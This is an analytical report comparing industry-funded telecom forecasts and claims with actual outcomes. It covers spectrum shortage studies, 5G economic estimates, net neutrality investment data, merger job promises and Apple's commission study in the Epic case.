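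Sidenbladh expected services other than simple voice to earn $233 billion in 2010, at about $30 a month per subscriber, which implies some 650 million subscribers. According to 3GPP's *WCDMA & HSPA reach 500 Million customers* (2010), 3G/UMTS subscriptions reached 500 million in January 2010 and were still rising quickly. The subscriber forecast was therefore about right, but the spending forecast was not. Sidenbladh had expected non-voice services to overtake voice by the third year. According to Madadi's *3G/UMTS Lessons Learnt* (2007), Western operators still earned most of their data revenue from ordinary text messages, although Japanese and South Korean operators earned a good deal from other services. Fierce Network's *Are spectrum auctions good business for society* carried a consultancy's view that revenue per user had fallen in many countries. Operators seldom reported 3G revenue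 separately, so nobody can calculate the exact error in the $320 billion forecast.

Forrester, a research firm, made a more pessimistic forecast at the time. After interviewing 26 mobile operators, it predicted that traditional revenue per user would fall by 36% between 2000 and 2005 and that the mobile internet would not make up the difference, though the operators themselves said it would. When the Forum announced its trillion-dollar forecast, Tech Monitor judged the method sound but thought the total optimistic, given how many members had staked their survival on 3G. The arithmetic was sound, but the forecast's weak point was its assumption that people would pay extra for each new service. Many of those services later came free with a general data plan.

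### The shortage due in 2010

In November 2007 Nemertes Research, an American consultancy, published a study part-funded by the Internet Innovation Alliance, whose members included AT&T, Level 3, Nortel and Alcatel-Lucent. Nemertes compared projected traffic with projected capacity to estimate when traffic would exceed capacity. It concluded that the network's core could handle almost any demand, but that access lines to North American homes and offices would probably become inadequate within three to five years (beSpacific's *The Internet Singularity, Delayed*). To close the gap, US providers would have to spend $42–55 billion on top of the $72 billion they already planned, according to Advanced Television's *User demand could outpace bandwidth* (2007).

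Newspapers turned the Nemertes forecast into a warning that the internet might fail in 2010. Speed Matters, a broadband campaign run by the main US telecom union, used it in *Study* to argue that "our government must act now". The union's members build and maintain the networks. Opponents in the dispute over net neutrality, the rule that providers must treat all traffic alike, called the study "astroturfing", according to Datamation's *Demise of Internet Greatly Exaggerated*. A Nemertes analyst responded in a comment on CircleID (2007) with links to the full study and a statement of how it was funded, which is more than many consultancies offer.

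The shortage Nemertes forecast did not arrive. By late 2011 Netflix alone accounted for about a third of peak-time downloads on North American fixed lines, according to the network-equipment firm Sandvine, and connection speeds were still rising. US providers' capital spending fell in the recession of 2009 and did not later rise on the scale Nemertes wanted, so the warning did not avert a shortage by prompting that investment. Much of the added capacity came from better equipment on existing lines. Nemertes had correctly identified the access lines as the weak point but overestimated how much money the upgrade would take.

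Other warnings in 2007 confused growth in digital information with growth in network traffic. The trade paper *The Exabyte Internet*, which the US Justice Department's antitrust division has on its website, cited a forecast by the market research firm IDC that the amount of digital information people created and copied would grow sixfold by 2010. Much of that information, such as photographs on a camera's memory card, never crosses a network.

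### How many megahertz?

Mobile operators can carry more traffic by using more spectrum, building more antenna sites, or sending more data over each megahertz (MHz, the unit for the width of a block of frequencies). Forecasts of spectrum need rest on a division:

spectrum needed = spectrum in use × traffic growth ÷ (growth in sites × growth in efficiency).

In "Mobile Broadband: The Benefits of Additional Spectrum" (October 2010), FCC staff averaged three outside forecasts, one of them from the equipment maker Cisco, and expected US mobile data traffic to grow 35-fold between 2009 and 2014. They assumed that the number of cell sites would grow by 7% a year, or 40% over the period. If the traffic each site can carry per MHz also doubles, 35 times the traffic requires 12.5 times as much spectrum for data. The staff projected a shortfall of about 275 MHz by 2014. The FCC was itself an interested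 party, because the paper supported its existing plan to release 500 MHz within ten years.

The traffic forecast was reasonable. CTIA, the trade association of US mobile operators, counted 108 billion megabytes in the second half of 2009 and 4.1 trillion in all of 2014, about 19 times the 2009 annual rate. For 2015 it counted 9.6 trillion, about 45 times the 2009 rate. Such a large jump in one year suggests that the 2014 count was too low, so the 35-fold growth the FCC forecast probably arrived on time or at most a year late.

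The predicted shortage did not occur. The next large auction did not close until January 2015, and operators needed years to put those frequencies to use. In the meantime they moved customers to 4G, built cells, pushed traffic onto Wi-Fi and raised prices. AT&T stopped selling unlimited data plans to new customers in June 2010. The division leaves out price and treats the number of sites as given, although operators decide how many to build partly by comparing the cost of a site with the cost of spectrum.

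CTIA then paid the consultancy Brattle Group to update the calculation. In 2015 Brattle estimated that US operators would need more than 350 MHz of additional spectrum by the end of 2019, assuming that traffic would grow nearly sixfold. By CTIA's count, it grew ninefold. Between the study and the deadline, the FCC auctioned only 70 MHz of the lower frequencies that carry most traffic, but average download speeds rose. This is the clearest test among the spectrum forecasts, because demand exceeded the forecast and the networks still improved without most of the spectrum Brattle said they would need. More spectrum might have made service cheaper or better, but operators did not need it to handle the growth in traffic.

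The ITU's spectrum estimates also appear to have been too high. In 2005 the UMTS Forum commissioned a study of future mobile traffic from Telecompetition, the consultancy behind its 3G revenue forecast, as an input to the ITU's calculations. The ITU estimated in 2006 that a country would need 1,280–1,720 MHz by 2020, and in 2013, ahead of the next world radio conference, it raised the estimate to 1,340–1,960 MHz. American operators entered 2020 with a little over 700 MHz below 3 GHz, about half the low end of either estimate, plus a large amount of very high-frequency spectrum that carried little traffic.

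In 2023 Brattle, again for CTIA, forecast a spectrum shortage of about 400 MHz by 2027 and 1,400 MHz by 2032. In 2025 Congress told the government to find 800 MHz for auction, though not necessarily because of the forecast, since the mobile industry had many other ways to press for that and auctions also raise money for the budget. The forecast dates have not yet passed, and recent traffic figures are mixed. In the United States traffic rose from 100 trillion megabytes in 2023 to about 132 trillion in 2024, partly because many households now use mobile networks for home broadband. Worldwide, Ericsson's *Mobility Report* series put annual growth at 88% in late 2018 and about 20% in the autumn of 2025. Extending the 2018 rate to 2025 would have overestimated traffic many times over.

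### 5G and the year 2035

In a 2017 study paid for by the chip designer Qualcomm, the research firm IHS estimated that 5G would enable $12.3 trillion of sales worldwide in 2035 and that the companies supplying it would support 22 million jobs. The ITU repeated the sales figure in a 2018 guide for regulators. The total counts gross sales, so a $1,000 machine containing a $100 part adds $1,100, and IHS did not claim that the sales would be lost without 5G. The 2019 edition raised the estimate to $13.2 trillion, and the 2020 edition put it at $13.1 trillion. The total fell by less than 1% between those two editions even though a pandemic had begun, which suggests that the 2035 figure responds very little to events.

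Nobody can test the 5G forecast for another nine years, but some of its preconditions can already be measured. Adoption has been fast. Ericsson counted about 2.9 billion 5G subscriptions at the end of 2025, roughly a third of all mobile subscriptions. But mobile operators' worldwide revenue has stayed a little above $1 trillion a year. As with 3G, customers adopted the new technology and paid about the same as before. Gains in factories or hospitals could still come later, and they would not appear in operators' accounts.

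In a 2017 study for CTIA, Accenture forecast that US operators would invest $275 billion in 5G over seven years, creating three million jobs and adding $500 billion to GDP. The FCC repeated these figures in a 2018 order that limited what cities could charge for small antennas. CTIA's own surveys show about $190 billion of capital spending on all network generations between 2018 and 2023. A seventh year at the same average would bring the total to about $220 billion, so operators fell short of the forecast even if every dollar went to 5G. The jobs forecast can't be tested because no statistic separates jobs that exist because of 5G from other jobs.

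### 900,000 mobile phones

The most famous error in telecom forecasting was an underestimate. In the early 1980s AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use in 2000, and McKinsey answered about 900,000. The United States alone had about 109 million subscribers at the end of that year, roughly 120 times as many. AT&T stayed out of the mobile business and later paid more than $11 billion for the mobile operator McCaw.

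McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. AT&T was deciding whether to invest its own money, so a low forecast served no lobbying purpose. McKinsey reportedly pointed to heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and expensive calls, which were real problems at the time and which engineers later fixed. The story should be treated with some caution because it survives mainly through retellings. In 1999, *The Economist* described the 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world, while most later versions apply it to the United States. The worldwide total in 2000 was about 740 million, so if the forecast was for the whole world, the error would be about 800-fold.

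### Interest, short runs and surprise

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was mostly an error of extrapolation. Traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, and people assumed that this growth would continue indefinitely. IDC made a milder version of the same mistake. eWeek's *Net Slowing Down?* reported its forecast that worldwide traffic would grow 93-fold between 2000 and 2005, or 147% a year. US traffic had grown only about 36-fold by the end of 2007, two years after the forecast period ended. IDC sold its research to the industry, but the growth of the late 1990s is enough to explain its forecast.

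The interests of the parties involved help explain why a bad number lasts and which assumptions stay fixed. Engineers at large providers knew that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days, as was claimed, but had reasons not to correct the claim. One of Odlyzko's informants recalled that engineers used to double the marketing department's forecasts, but that at the height of the boom the marketers demanded twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. The Nemertes and Brattle studies held constant factors that their sponsors could change, such as the number of antenna sites. This made the shortage look unavoidable, when it depended partly on what operators preferred to pay for.

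When demand is uncertain, forecasts err in both directions, and McKinsey's is only the best-known one that was too low. In 2011 the UMTS Forum forecast that mobile networks would carry 127 exabytes (127 billion gigabytes) in 2020, 33 times as much as in 2010, according to 3GPP's *33x data growth predicted over 10yrs* (2011). The Forum's members wanted more spectrum, and European regulators cited the forecast when they considered releasing some, so a high number would have suited the Forum. But by the end of 2020 networks were carrying about 49 exabytes a month by Ericsson's count, and the year's total was roughly four times the forecast. Mallinson's *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE* noted how little forecasters could have known about devices. Analysts hardly recognised tablets as a category before Apple announced the iPad in January 2010.

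These causes overlap. The UMTS Forum's 3G revenue forecast reflected the industry's hopes, the recent success of second-generation phones, and uncertainty about what people would do with a connected handset. Nobody can tell how much each contributed to the error. The direction of forecast errors helps a little, because interest should push forecasts in the sponsor's favour, while uncertainty should scatter them. Forecasts of physical quantities were scattered, with 3G subscribers and US mobile traffic close to the forecast and global mobile traffic far above it. The forecasts of shortages and dollar totals that can be checked all missed in the direction that suited their publishers.

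### The forecasts nobody remembers

That pattern rests on a small, unrepresentative sample. People retell the McKinsey and 100-day stories because the errors were enormous, so a list of famous forecasts makes forecasting look worse than it is. Accurate forecasts get less attention. While the 100-day claim was still circulating, the consultancies Probe Research and Ovum had estimated that the internet was growing at close to a doubling each year. So did a joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, which relied partly on Odlyzko's work and is rarely mentioned alongside the forecast of 900,000 phones. The Forum's fourfold underestimate of 2011 is also almost forgotten, perhaps because it embarrassed no one and hurt no investors.

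A fair estimate of average error would require every telecom forecast made in a given period, including those that sponsors never published. Researchers have attempted this for public roads and railways. The cases here cannot show the average error, but they are better evidence of how errors arise. The 2015 Brattle study is especially useful because its assumptions and deadline were explicit.

| Forecast | Who paid or published | Figure | Policy use | Outcome |
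|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic, 1997–98 | WorldCom/UUNET, repeated by the US Commerce Department | Doubles every 100 days | Case for light regulation | Roughly doubled each year |
| 3G revenue, 2001 | UMTS Forum | $320bn in 2010 | Reassurance after the auctions | Subscribers about right, spending per user too high |
| Access capacity, 2007 | Nemertes, part-funded by the Internet Innovation Alliance | Shortage in 3–5 years | Calls for government action on broadband | No general shortage |
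| US spectrum, 2010 | FCC | 35-fold traffic, 275 MHz short by 2014 | Plan to release 500 MHz | Traffic about right, networks coped |
| Mobile traffic, 2011 | UMTS Forum | 127 exabytes in 2020 | Cited by European regulators | About four times too low |
| Spectrum for 2020, 2013 | ITU | 1,340–1,960 MHz | World radio conference | US managed with about half the lower figure |
| US spectrum, 2015 | Brattle for CTIA | Over 350 MHz more by 2019 | Case for more auctions | 70 MHz of lower frequencies auctioned, speeds rose |
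| US spectrum, 2023 | Brattle for CTIA | 400 MHz short by 2027 | Case for more auctions | Not yet due |
| 5G sales, 2017 | IHS for Qualcomm | $12.3tn in 2035 | Repeated by the ITU | Not yet due; operators' revenue flat |
| 5G investment, 2017 | Accenture for CTIA | $275bn in seven years | FCC order on small antennas | About $220bn, on all generations |
| Mobile phones, early 1980s | McKinsey for AT&T | 900,000 in 2000 | None; a business decision | 109 million in the US alone |

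## Did network investment and jobs follow the predictions made in telecom disputes?

Claims that a rule will cut investment or that a merger will create jobs are harder to check than traffic forecasts, which anyone can compare with actual traffic. Checking these claims requires estimating what would have happened without the rule or merger. Companies and their opponents have fought over such claims in the US net neutrality debate, the European network fee debate, and two mergers involving T-Mobile.

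### Net neutrality and the direction of investment

In February 2015 the FCC barred broadband providers from blocking or slowing particular traffic, or taking payment to favour it. To give the rules a legal basis, it classified broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which also governs telephone companies. Much of the opposition was to Title II, because it could one day let the FCC regulate prices, which the agency had promised not to do. A new majority at the FCC voted for repeal in December 2017.

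Before the FCC's Title II rules took effect, the economist Hal Singer forecast that price regulation and similar measures could cut providers' capital spending by 5–12% a year from its 2014 level of $77 billion, according to the Progressive Policy Institute (2015), where Singer was a senior fellow. USTelecom, the association of the large telephone companies, counted $78.4 billion in 2014, $77.9 billion in 2015 and about $76 billion in 2016 (Brogan, *Broadband Investment Dropped in 2016*). These drops of 0.6% and 2.4% were smaller than Singer forecast, even if the rules caused all of the decline. But the forecast assumed price regulation, which the FCC never imposed, so it was never properly tested. Brogan drew no conclusion about how much of the decline Title II had caused.

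*It's Working* (Turner, 2017), published by Free Press, a campaign group that supported the rules, found that the combined capital spending of 24 publicly traded providers was 5% higher in 2015–2016 than in 2013–2014. The FCC, under its new chairman Ajit Pai, instead cited a drop of 5.6%, or $3.6 billion, among the 12 largest providers, which matches a calculation by Singer. The Free State Foundation (2017), a think tank opposed to the rules, found a 7% drop among 16 providers.

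| Providers counted | Years compared | Change in capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 24 listed providers (Turner) | 2013–14 with 2015–16 | +5% |
| The same, without AT&T and Sprint | 2013–14 with 2015–16 | +9% |
| 12 largest providers (Singer) | 2014 with 2016 | −5.6% |
| 16 large providers (Free State Foundation) | 2014 with 2016 | −7.0% |
| Whole industry (Brogan) | 2014 with 2016 | −3.1% |
| Whole industry, same data | 2012 with 2016 | +9.5% |

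The choice of baseline year can change whether investment appears to have risen or fallen. Investment in 2014 was the highest since 2001, so almost any comparison that starts there shows a decline. Trend lines also depend on the starting year. The Free State Foundation began its line in 2003, when investment had just hit its lowest point since 1996. A straight line fitted to the yearly totals in USTelecom (2017) from 2003 to 2014 predicts $79 billion for 2016, which is $3 billion more than providers invested. If the line starts in 1996, the first year of the series, it slopes downwards because of the dot-com boom and predicts about $68 billion, almost $8 billion less than they invested.

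The choice of baseline affects the result more than adjusting for inflation does. Ford (2017), in *Reclassification and Investment*, converted Turner's figures into 2015 dollars, found that spending fell by 1.8% in 2016, and concluded that "all sides of the debate agree" that investment was down. George Ford is chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank that opposes Title II. His table also shows that spending rose by 3.2% in 2015, the first year of the rules, and that spending in 2016 was 1.4% above 2014. Total spending in 2015 and 2016 was 2.5% above the total for 2013 and 2014.

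Accounting categories explain part of the remaining difference. Sprint counted the phones it bought and leased to customers as capital spending. Leasing grew quickly from late 2014, so including the phones raises the totals for later years. AT&T's purchase of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV in 2015 also raises the later totals, because AT&T did not report DirecTV's capital spending separately. Critics of Title II left out the phones because they are not networks. Turner replied that nobody leaves out the modems that cable companies buy and lease to customers. Turner's better reply is that the 22 providers other than AT&T and Sprint, which neither adjustment affects, raised their spending by 9%.

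Leaving out AT&T removes almost a third of the industry's investment from that comparison. But AT&T's decline has a documented cause. In 2012 it announced Project VIP, a three-year programme to finish its 4G network and upgrade its fixed lines, and told investors that spending would return to normal afterwards. Free Press' *Pai and Think-Tank Ally Are Wrong About Net Neutrality* (2015) attributed almost all of the drop in the first half of 2015 to the end of that programme. As Ford argued against Turner, sums and trends like these cannot measure the effect of the rules in either direction. Ford also observed that providers had settled their 2015 budgets long before the FCC acted, which weakens any claim about the rules' effect that year, including the claim that they helped.

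### Ford's missing billions

Ford tried to supply the counterfactual with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the affected industry with the change in industries that the rule does not touch:

effect = (telecom after − telecom before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

According to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, Ford estimated that investment between 2011 and 2015 fell short of expectations by $30–40 billion a year. Ford dated the effect from 2010, when the FCC's chairman first raised the possibility of Title II regulation. The method compares growth in telecom investment with growth in a comparison group. For example, if telecom investment rises by 10% and the group's by 17%, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that telecom investment would otherwise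 have grown at the same rate as the group's. The estimated shortfall is about half of what the entire broadband industry spent in an average year of that period by USTelecom's count, but Ford used a wider official series that included broadcasting and film.

The FCC relied on a later version of this work when it repealed the rules. Truth on the Market's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2023) quotes the agency naming Ford's study among those that controlled "most carefully" for other influences. Seven years later, with a Democratic majority, the agency tested the study again and rejected it. The government had since revised its investment data. Ford's original data showed real telecom investment 6.2% lower in 2011–2016 than in 2004–2009, but the revised data showed it 10.2% higher. When the FCC ran Ford's model on the revised data, the estimated loss shrank from about 20% to 6.2%, which was not statistically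 significant. It shrank to 2.7% when the FCC also removed transport and warehousing, one of the five comparison industries. Online shopping had set off a boom in warehouses after 2010, which made telecom look weak by comparison.

*In Response to the FCC…* (Ford 2024) argues that new data require a new comparison group. With five newly chosen industries, the estimated loss returned to about 17%. A method that weights industries by how well they track telecom before 2010 also gave a large loss, but the FCC pointed out that it gave the most weight to transport and warehousing, the industry the agency had already objected to. When Ford extends the data to 2022, the estimated loss grows to about 24%, even though the FCC had dropped Title II four years earlier. Ford concludes that the rules' effect worsened, but the comparison group may have kept growing faster than telecom for other reasons.

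Research on the other side also had an interested sponsor. Christopher Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, which represented large internet companies and supported net neutrality rules, and published a study for it in 2017. In the 2019 journal article *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*, Hooton examined the rule changes of 2010, 2015 and 2017 using the quarterly accounts of listed telecom firms. Proponents welcomed the paper as evidence that the rules had no effect on investment. The Phoenix Center (2019) pointed out Hooton's job. Brogan (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment*, arguing that Hooton's data did not measure capital investment at all. Hooton had used newly incurred spending because it reflects current decisions better than payments on old bills do. That aim is sensible,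 but the figure is not a total of what firms invested, so it could miss an effect on investment.

Burkholder and Lim (2019), two students at Duke University, looked at where providers offered service rather than how much they spent. The odds that a new provider would enter a census block in any six-month period were 7.17% lower after the order than before. They could not draw a conclusion about investment by providers already there. Because they also compared two periods, anything else that changed in 2015 could have caused the drop.

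### After the repeal, and across countries

USTelecom soon reported a recovery in broadband investment. Spalter (2018), in *Broadband CapEx Investment Looking Up in 2017*, linked it to new "pro-consumer policy incentives", and Next TV's *Phoenix Center* gave the final totals as $76.3 billion in 2017 against a revised $74.8 billion in 2016. But the FCC did not vote to repeal Title II regulation until mid-December 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018, so nearly all of the 2017 increase happened while Title II was in force. Providers may have expected the repeal after the 2016 election, but expectations could be used to explain a rise or fall in almost any year.

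By the association's later counts, spending was about $80 billion in 2018 and slightly less in each of the next two years, so it stayed nearly flat for three years after the repeal. It then rose to about $102 billion in 2022 and fell in 2023. The rise coincided with inflation, the spread of 5G, cheap credit early on and a rush to lay fibre after the pandemic. Carr (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* that Title II had depressed wireless investment in 2016 and 2017. The FCC answered that carriers had mostly finished their 4G networks by then and began to build 5G in 2018. Free Press (2024) reported in a filing in the same proceeding that no provider had mentioned Title II on its investor calls about 2023, even though Title II was about to return. Executives may have reasons to sound calm on such calls, but they also have legal duties not to hide a serious risk.

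Comparing countries avoids relying on a single date in American policy. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed paper, followed 32 developed countries from 2003 to 2019 and found that net neutrality rules were associated with 45% less investment in new fibre connections. The model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them. The FCC raised two objections that carry some weight. Japan and South Korea, among the first to adopt rules, already had fibre on more than half of their broadband lines, so their growth was bound to slow. And in the one version that corrected for a known bias in such models, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The agency was defending its own rules, but anyone can check both points. The paper is still the best evidence that strict rules may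 slow fibre investment, but it isn't strong enough to support a figure of 45%, and the regulations it covers differ a good deal.

The American case ended without a finding on investment. In January 2025, in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC*, a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's April 2024 order restoring Title II, based on its reading of the statute's definitions. The American evidence rules out a collapse as large as the biggest forecasts implied, but it can't separate a small effect, in either direction, from the investment cycles of a few large companies.

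### Who should pay for Europe's networks

European telecom operators have long wanted the companies that send the most traffic, such as Google, Netflix and Meta, to help pay for the operators' networks. In May 2022 their association ETNO (now Connect Europe) released *Europe's internet ecosystem*, a study by the consultancy Axon Partners Group. Axon estimated that "policy action" could add €72 billion to GDP and 840,000 jobs in 2025. The estimate assumes that the technology companies would pay €20 billion a year, a sum Axon calls "illustrative".

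Five months later the consultancy Analysys Mason published *The Impact of Tech Companies' Network Investment* (Abecassis, Kende and colleagues, 2022) for INCOMPAS, an American association that includes internet companies and smaller network operators. The study followed similar work.

| Question | Axon for ETNO | Analysys Mason |
|---|---|---|
| What area does it cover? | The EU | The world |
| Does traffic raise network costs? | Yes, by tens of billions of euros a year | Not by much in fixed networks |
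| What do content companies already contribute? | Little or nothing to national networks | $883 billion of infrastructure, 2011–2021 |
| What would operators gain? | An assumed €20 billion a year | Over $5 billion a year already saved |
| Wider effect | €72 billion of GDP and 840,000 jobs | No matching total for Europe |

The central disagreement is about cost. Analysys Mason's *IP interconnection on the internet* (2022) argued that costs in fixed networks do not rise much with traffic. Most of the expense of a fibre line is in digging the trench, which costs the same however much a household watches. Mobile networks are different, since more traffic in a busy area can require more sites or spectrum. Operators prefer to assign each company a share of total cost based on its traffic, which gives a large sum even where an extra film costs the network almost nothing.

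The investment figures also measure different things. Analysys Mason's *The synergies between content and networks* counts hosting, long-distance transport and content delivery in the $883 billion. Hosting means data centres, which content companies need for their own business whether or not operators benefit. Storing popular films near viewers saves operators an estimated $5 billion a year worldwide, which is small compared with the total investment. Strand Consult's *Fact Check on Analysys Mason's Claims on Big Tech Investments* disputed the consultancy's claims and stressed that American technology companies had commissioned the series. Strand Consult argues that operators should be allowed to recover costs from those companies.

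The weak step in Axon's forecast is the one from the payment to the GDP gain. Each euro paid would add €3.60 of output, and the €20 billion payment comes to less than €24,000 for each of the 840,000 jobs, so most of the jobs must come from indirect effects. The gain also requires operators to spend the money on networks instead of dividends or debt. Because a fee moves money between industries, a net estimate would have to subtract what content companies would otherwise have done with it, including their own investment in Europe. After analysts attacked the report, an Axon partner said in Light Reading's *Don't blame messenger on making Big Tech pay, says Axon exec* that they had aimed at the wrong target. That is partly fair, because ETNO's release put the benefits in its headline, while Axon described the payment behind them as illustrative.

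BEREC, the body that brings together the EU's national telecom regulators, published a preliminary assessment in October 2022 that found no evidence to justify fees based on traffic. It judged the cost of handling extra traffic to be low relative to total network costs and warned that operators could exploit their control over access to customers. It also noted that customers request the traffic and already pay for their connections. Opponents of the fees, including the German commercial broadcasters in VAUNET (2022), immediately used the assessment. BEREC had opposed a similar ETNO proposal in 2012, but it had no stake in either industry's revenue. The Internet Society, which campaigned against the fees, wrote in *In One Corner, Large Telecom Operators. In the Other, Everybody Else* that only operators supported them.

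The EU did not introduce a compulsory network usage fee. In August 2025 it promised the United States, in a joint statement on trade, that it would not adopt one, and the Commission's January 2026 proposal for a Digital Networks Act relied on voluntary cooperation between networks and content companies. American trade pressure could have produced this outcome without any of the studies. Because no fee was introduced, the €72 billion estimate cannot be tested against events. Investment continued without the payments, with fibre reaching roughly 69% of EU homes in 2024, up from about half in 2021, but it is still unknown whether investment would have been faster with them.

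### The merger that AT&T said it needed

In March 2011 AT&T agreed to buy T-Mobile's American business for $39 billion. In its application to the FCC, AT&T (2011) promised to extend 4G (LTE) coverage to more than 97% of Americans, 55 million more people than it had planned, and said this would create jobs in small towns. The Communications Workers of America, the union at AT&T, predicted that the extra $8 billion the company would spend over seven years would create up to 96,000 jobs. That is about $83,000 per job, roughly enough to employ one person for a year. Spread over the seven years, the money would employ fewer than 14,000 people at a time.

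On 8 August AT&T's lawyers sent the FCC a letter about these plans, and an unredacted copy stayed public for a few hours. According to a passage quoted in Stop the Cap!'s *Welcome to AT&T's Document Dump* (2011), AT&T's management had concluded that covering 80% of the population was "the most that could be justified" unless it found a cheaper way to expand. The Rural Wireless Association's *AT&T Document Reveals Low Cost for AT&T Nationwide LTE Deployment* highlighted the $3.8 billion cost of going from 80% to 97%, which was less than a tenth of the price of T-Mobile.

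According to DSLReports, AT&T replied that the letter confirmed its earlier filings and that $3.8 billion was the cost with the merger. The 80% plan supports AT&T's statement that it had not intended to go further alone. But the letter weakened the impression that only a $39 billion purchase could bring 4G to rural America. It also suggested that the obstacle was the expected return, which competition could change.

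In November 2011 the FCC's staff concluded that competition would probably lead AT&T to extend 4G to about 97% of Americans without buying T-Mobile. They saw "no dispute" that the merger would reduce direct jobs, and found AT&T's claims about employment inconsistent with its own internal analyses of cost savings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC report criticizes AT&T bid to take over T-Mobile*. They also expected indirect job losses, since two separate companies would invest more than one. AT&T replied that the coverage finding was pure speculation and contradicted sworn declarations, according to TelecomLead's *AT&T response to FCC staff report*. Truth on the Market's *A Quick Assessment of the FCC's Appalling Staff Report* (2011) questioned how $8 billion of construction could fail to create jobs. The construction would create some jobs, but the staff were counting the net effect,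 which includes jobs lost at the call centres, shops and cell sites that a merged company would close.

AT&T abandoned the deal in December 2011. Eleven months later it announced Project VIP, whose completion lowered the net neutrality totals in 2015. The plan included extending 4G to 300 million people, around 94% of the population, by the end of 2014. AT&T met that target, coming close to its merger promise without the merger. This shows that the staff's forecast was much better than the company's sworn one, but it does not disprove every claim AT&T made, because AT&T bought other spectrum in the meantime and T-Mobile's spectrum might have brought the same coverage sooner. The job claims cannot be tested this way because the merger never happened.

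### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile and Sprint announced their merger in 2018. In congressional testimony, T-Mobile's chief executive Legere (2019) promised that the merged company would employ about 3,600 more people in its first year than the two companies would have separately, and more than 11,000 more by 2024. In the company blog post *Just the Facts on Jobs*, Legere (2019) promised 5,600 new customer-care jobs by 2021 and 600 new shops with about 5,000 staff, and cited Accenture's estimate for CTIA of three million 5G jobs.

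T-Mobile and Sprint had around 80,000 employees when they merged in April 2020, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile shrinks by more than 4,500 jobs in 2026* (2026). Stock Analysis' *T-Mobile US Employees* (2026) lists year-end figures of 75,000 in 2020 and 2021, 71,000 in 2022, 67,000 in 2023, 70,000 in 2024 and 75,000 in 2025. The 2025 increase came after T-Mobile bought another operator, UScellular. T-Mobile's parent, Deutsche Telekom, counted 70,036 T-Mobile employees at the end of 2025 and 65,365 in June 2026, probably converting part-time staff into full-time equivalents.

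Legere's promise compared the merged company's headcount with what T-Mobile and Sprint would have employed separately, so a falling headcount doesn't by itself break it. For T-Mobile to have employed 11,000 more people in 2024 than the separate companies would have, those companies would have needed to shrink to 59,000, a cut of 26%. That is conceivable, since PhoneArena reports that Verizon has shed 32,000 jobs since 2020, about a quarter of its staff, and that Sprint was failing. But Verizon has a shrinking landline business and T-Mobile was growing before the merger, which makes a cut that large less likely. The first-year promise is harder to defend, because the separate companies would have had to lose about 8,600 jobs by the end of 2020. The company very probably missed both targets, and its claim of "jobs-positive from Day One" was wrong as most listeners would have understood it.

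The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which had predicted that AT&T's merger would create 96,000 jobs, predicted that T-Mobile's merger with Sprint would eliminate 30,000. The union had organised AT&T's workers but not T-Mobile's, so it too was an interested party in both cases. CWA's *T-Mobile feels heat on jobs-related concerns* divides the loss into 25,500 jobs in overlapping shops and 4,500 at headquarters. For the shops, CWA (2019) assumed that each closure would eliminate eight jobs at an ordinary shop or three at a prepaid one, and that each ordinary shop that stayed open would gain one and a half.

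T-Mobile's payroll fell by at most 13,000 between the merger's closing and the end of 2023, less than half the job losses the union forecast. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the union also counted jobs at shops run by independent dealers, whose staff are not on T-Mobile's payroll. The forecast for headquarters jobs looks closer to what happened. In August 2023 T-Mobile announced about 5,000 cuts, mainly in corporate, back-office and technology roles, but that was more than three years after the merger, and other technology and telecom companies were also cutting such jobs.

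Legere switched categories in the same way. He counted "employees, dealers and contractors" to show that the union had been wrong about T-Mobile's purchase of MetroPCS in 2013, but the promise of 11,000 jobs covered only people on the payroll. T-Mobile does not publish a yearly count of dealers' staff, so outsiders cannot determine how many shop workers lost their jobs or how many would have lost them anyway.

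## What part do company-funded studies play in antitrust fights over technology platforms?

In a merger review, a company forecasts what it will do, while in a dispute over an app store it more often needs to estimate something that already exists, such as the value of its services to the businesses that depend on them. Outsiders usually see only the resulting study, but in Epic Games' case against Apple, a judge also obtained Apple's internal documents and could compare the date of a study with the date of the decision it was meant to support.

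### How Apple arrived at 27%

Epic, the maker of the game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the rules of the App Store. Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on digital goods that customers buy in iPhone apps, and at the time it barred developers from adding buttons or links to other ways of paying. After a trial in 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. She also found that the ban on links broke California's unfair competition law and ordered Apple to lift it.

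The order took effect in January 2024, after Apple had exhausted its appeals. Apple began allowing links but charged a 27% commission (as little as 12% for some developers) on purchases made within seven days of a customer following one. Epic went back to court, arguing that the fee defeated the order's purpose. Apple cited a January 2024 study, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group, of what its services were worth to developers. The study valued developer tools at 3–16% of a developer's revenue, distribution at 4–14%, and discovery (helping customers find apps) at 5–14%.

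The three ranges together total between 12% and 44%, with a midpoint of 28%, so the study appears to support a fee of 27%. But in an order of 30 April 2025, the judge found that Apple had settled on 27% in July 2023, six months before the date on the study, and was "seemingly justifying its decision after the fact". According to the appeal court's later opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Apple took its usual 30% and subtracted three points for the cost of processing a payment, which required no estimate of what the services are worth.

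The judge found that the Analysis Group report "did not materially factor into Apple's decision-making process" and called Apple's reliance on it a sham. Apple had some evidence to the contrary, since it hired Analysis Group in the spring of 2023 and its July 2023 presentation on the fee mentioned an Analysis Group report. Consultancies often give clients interim results, so the date on the report's cover does not prove that all the work came later. But the subtraction is good evidence for the judge's reading, because it produces exactly the fee that Apple charged.

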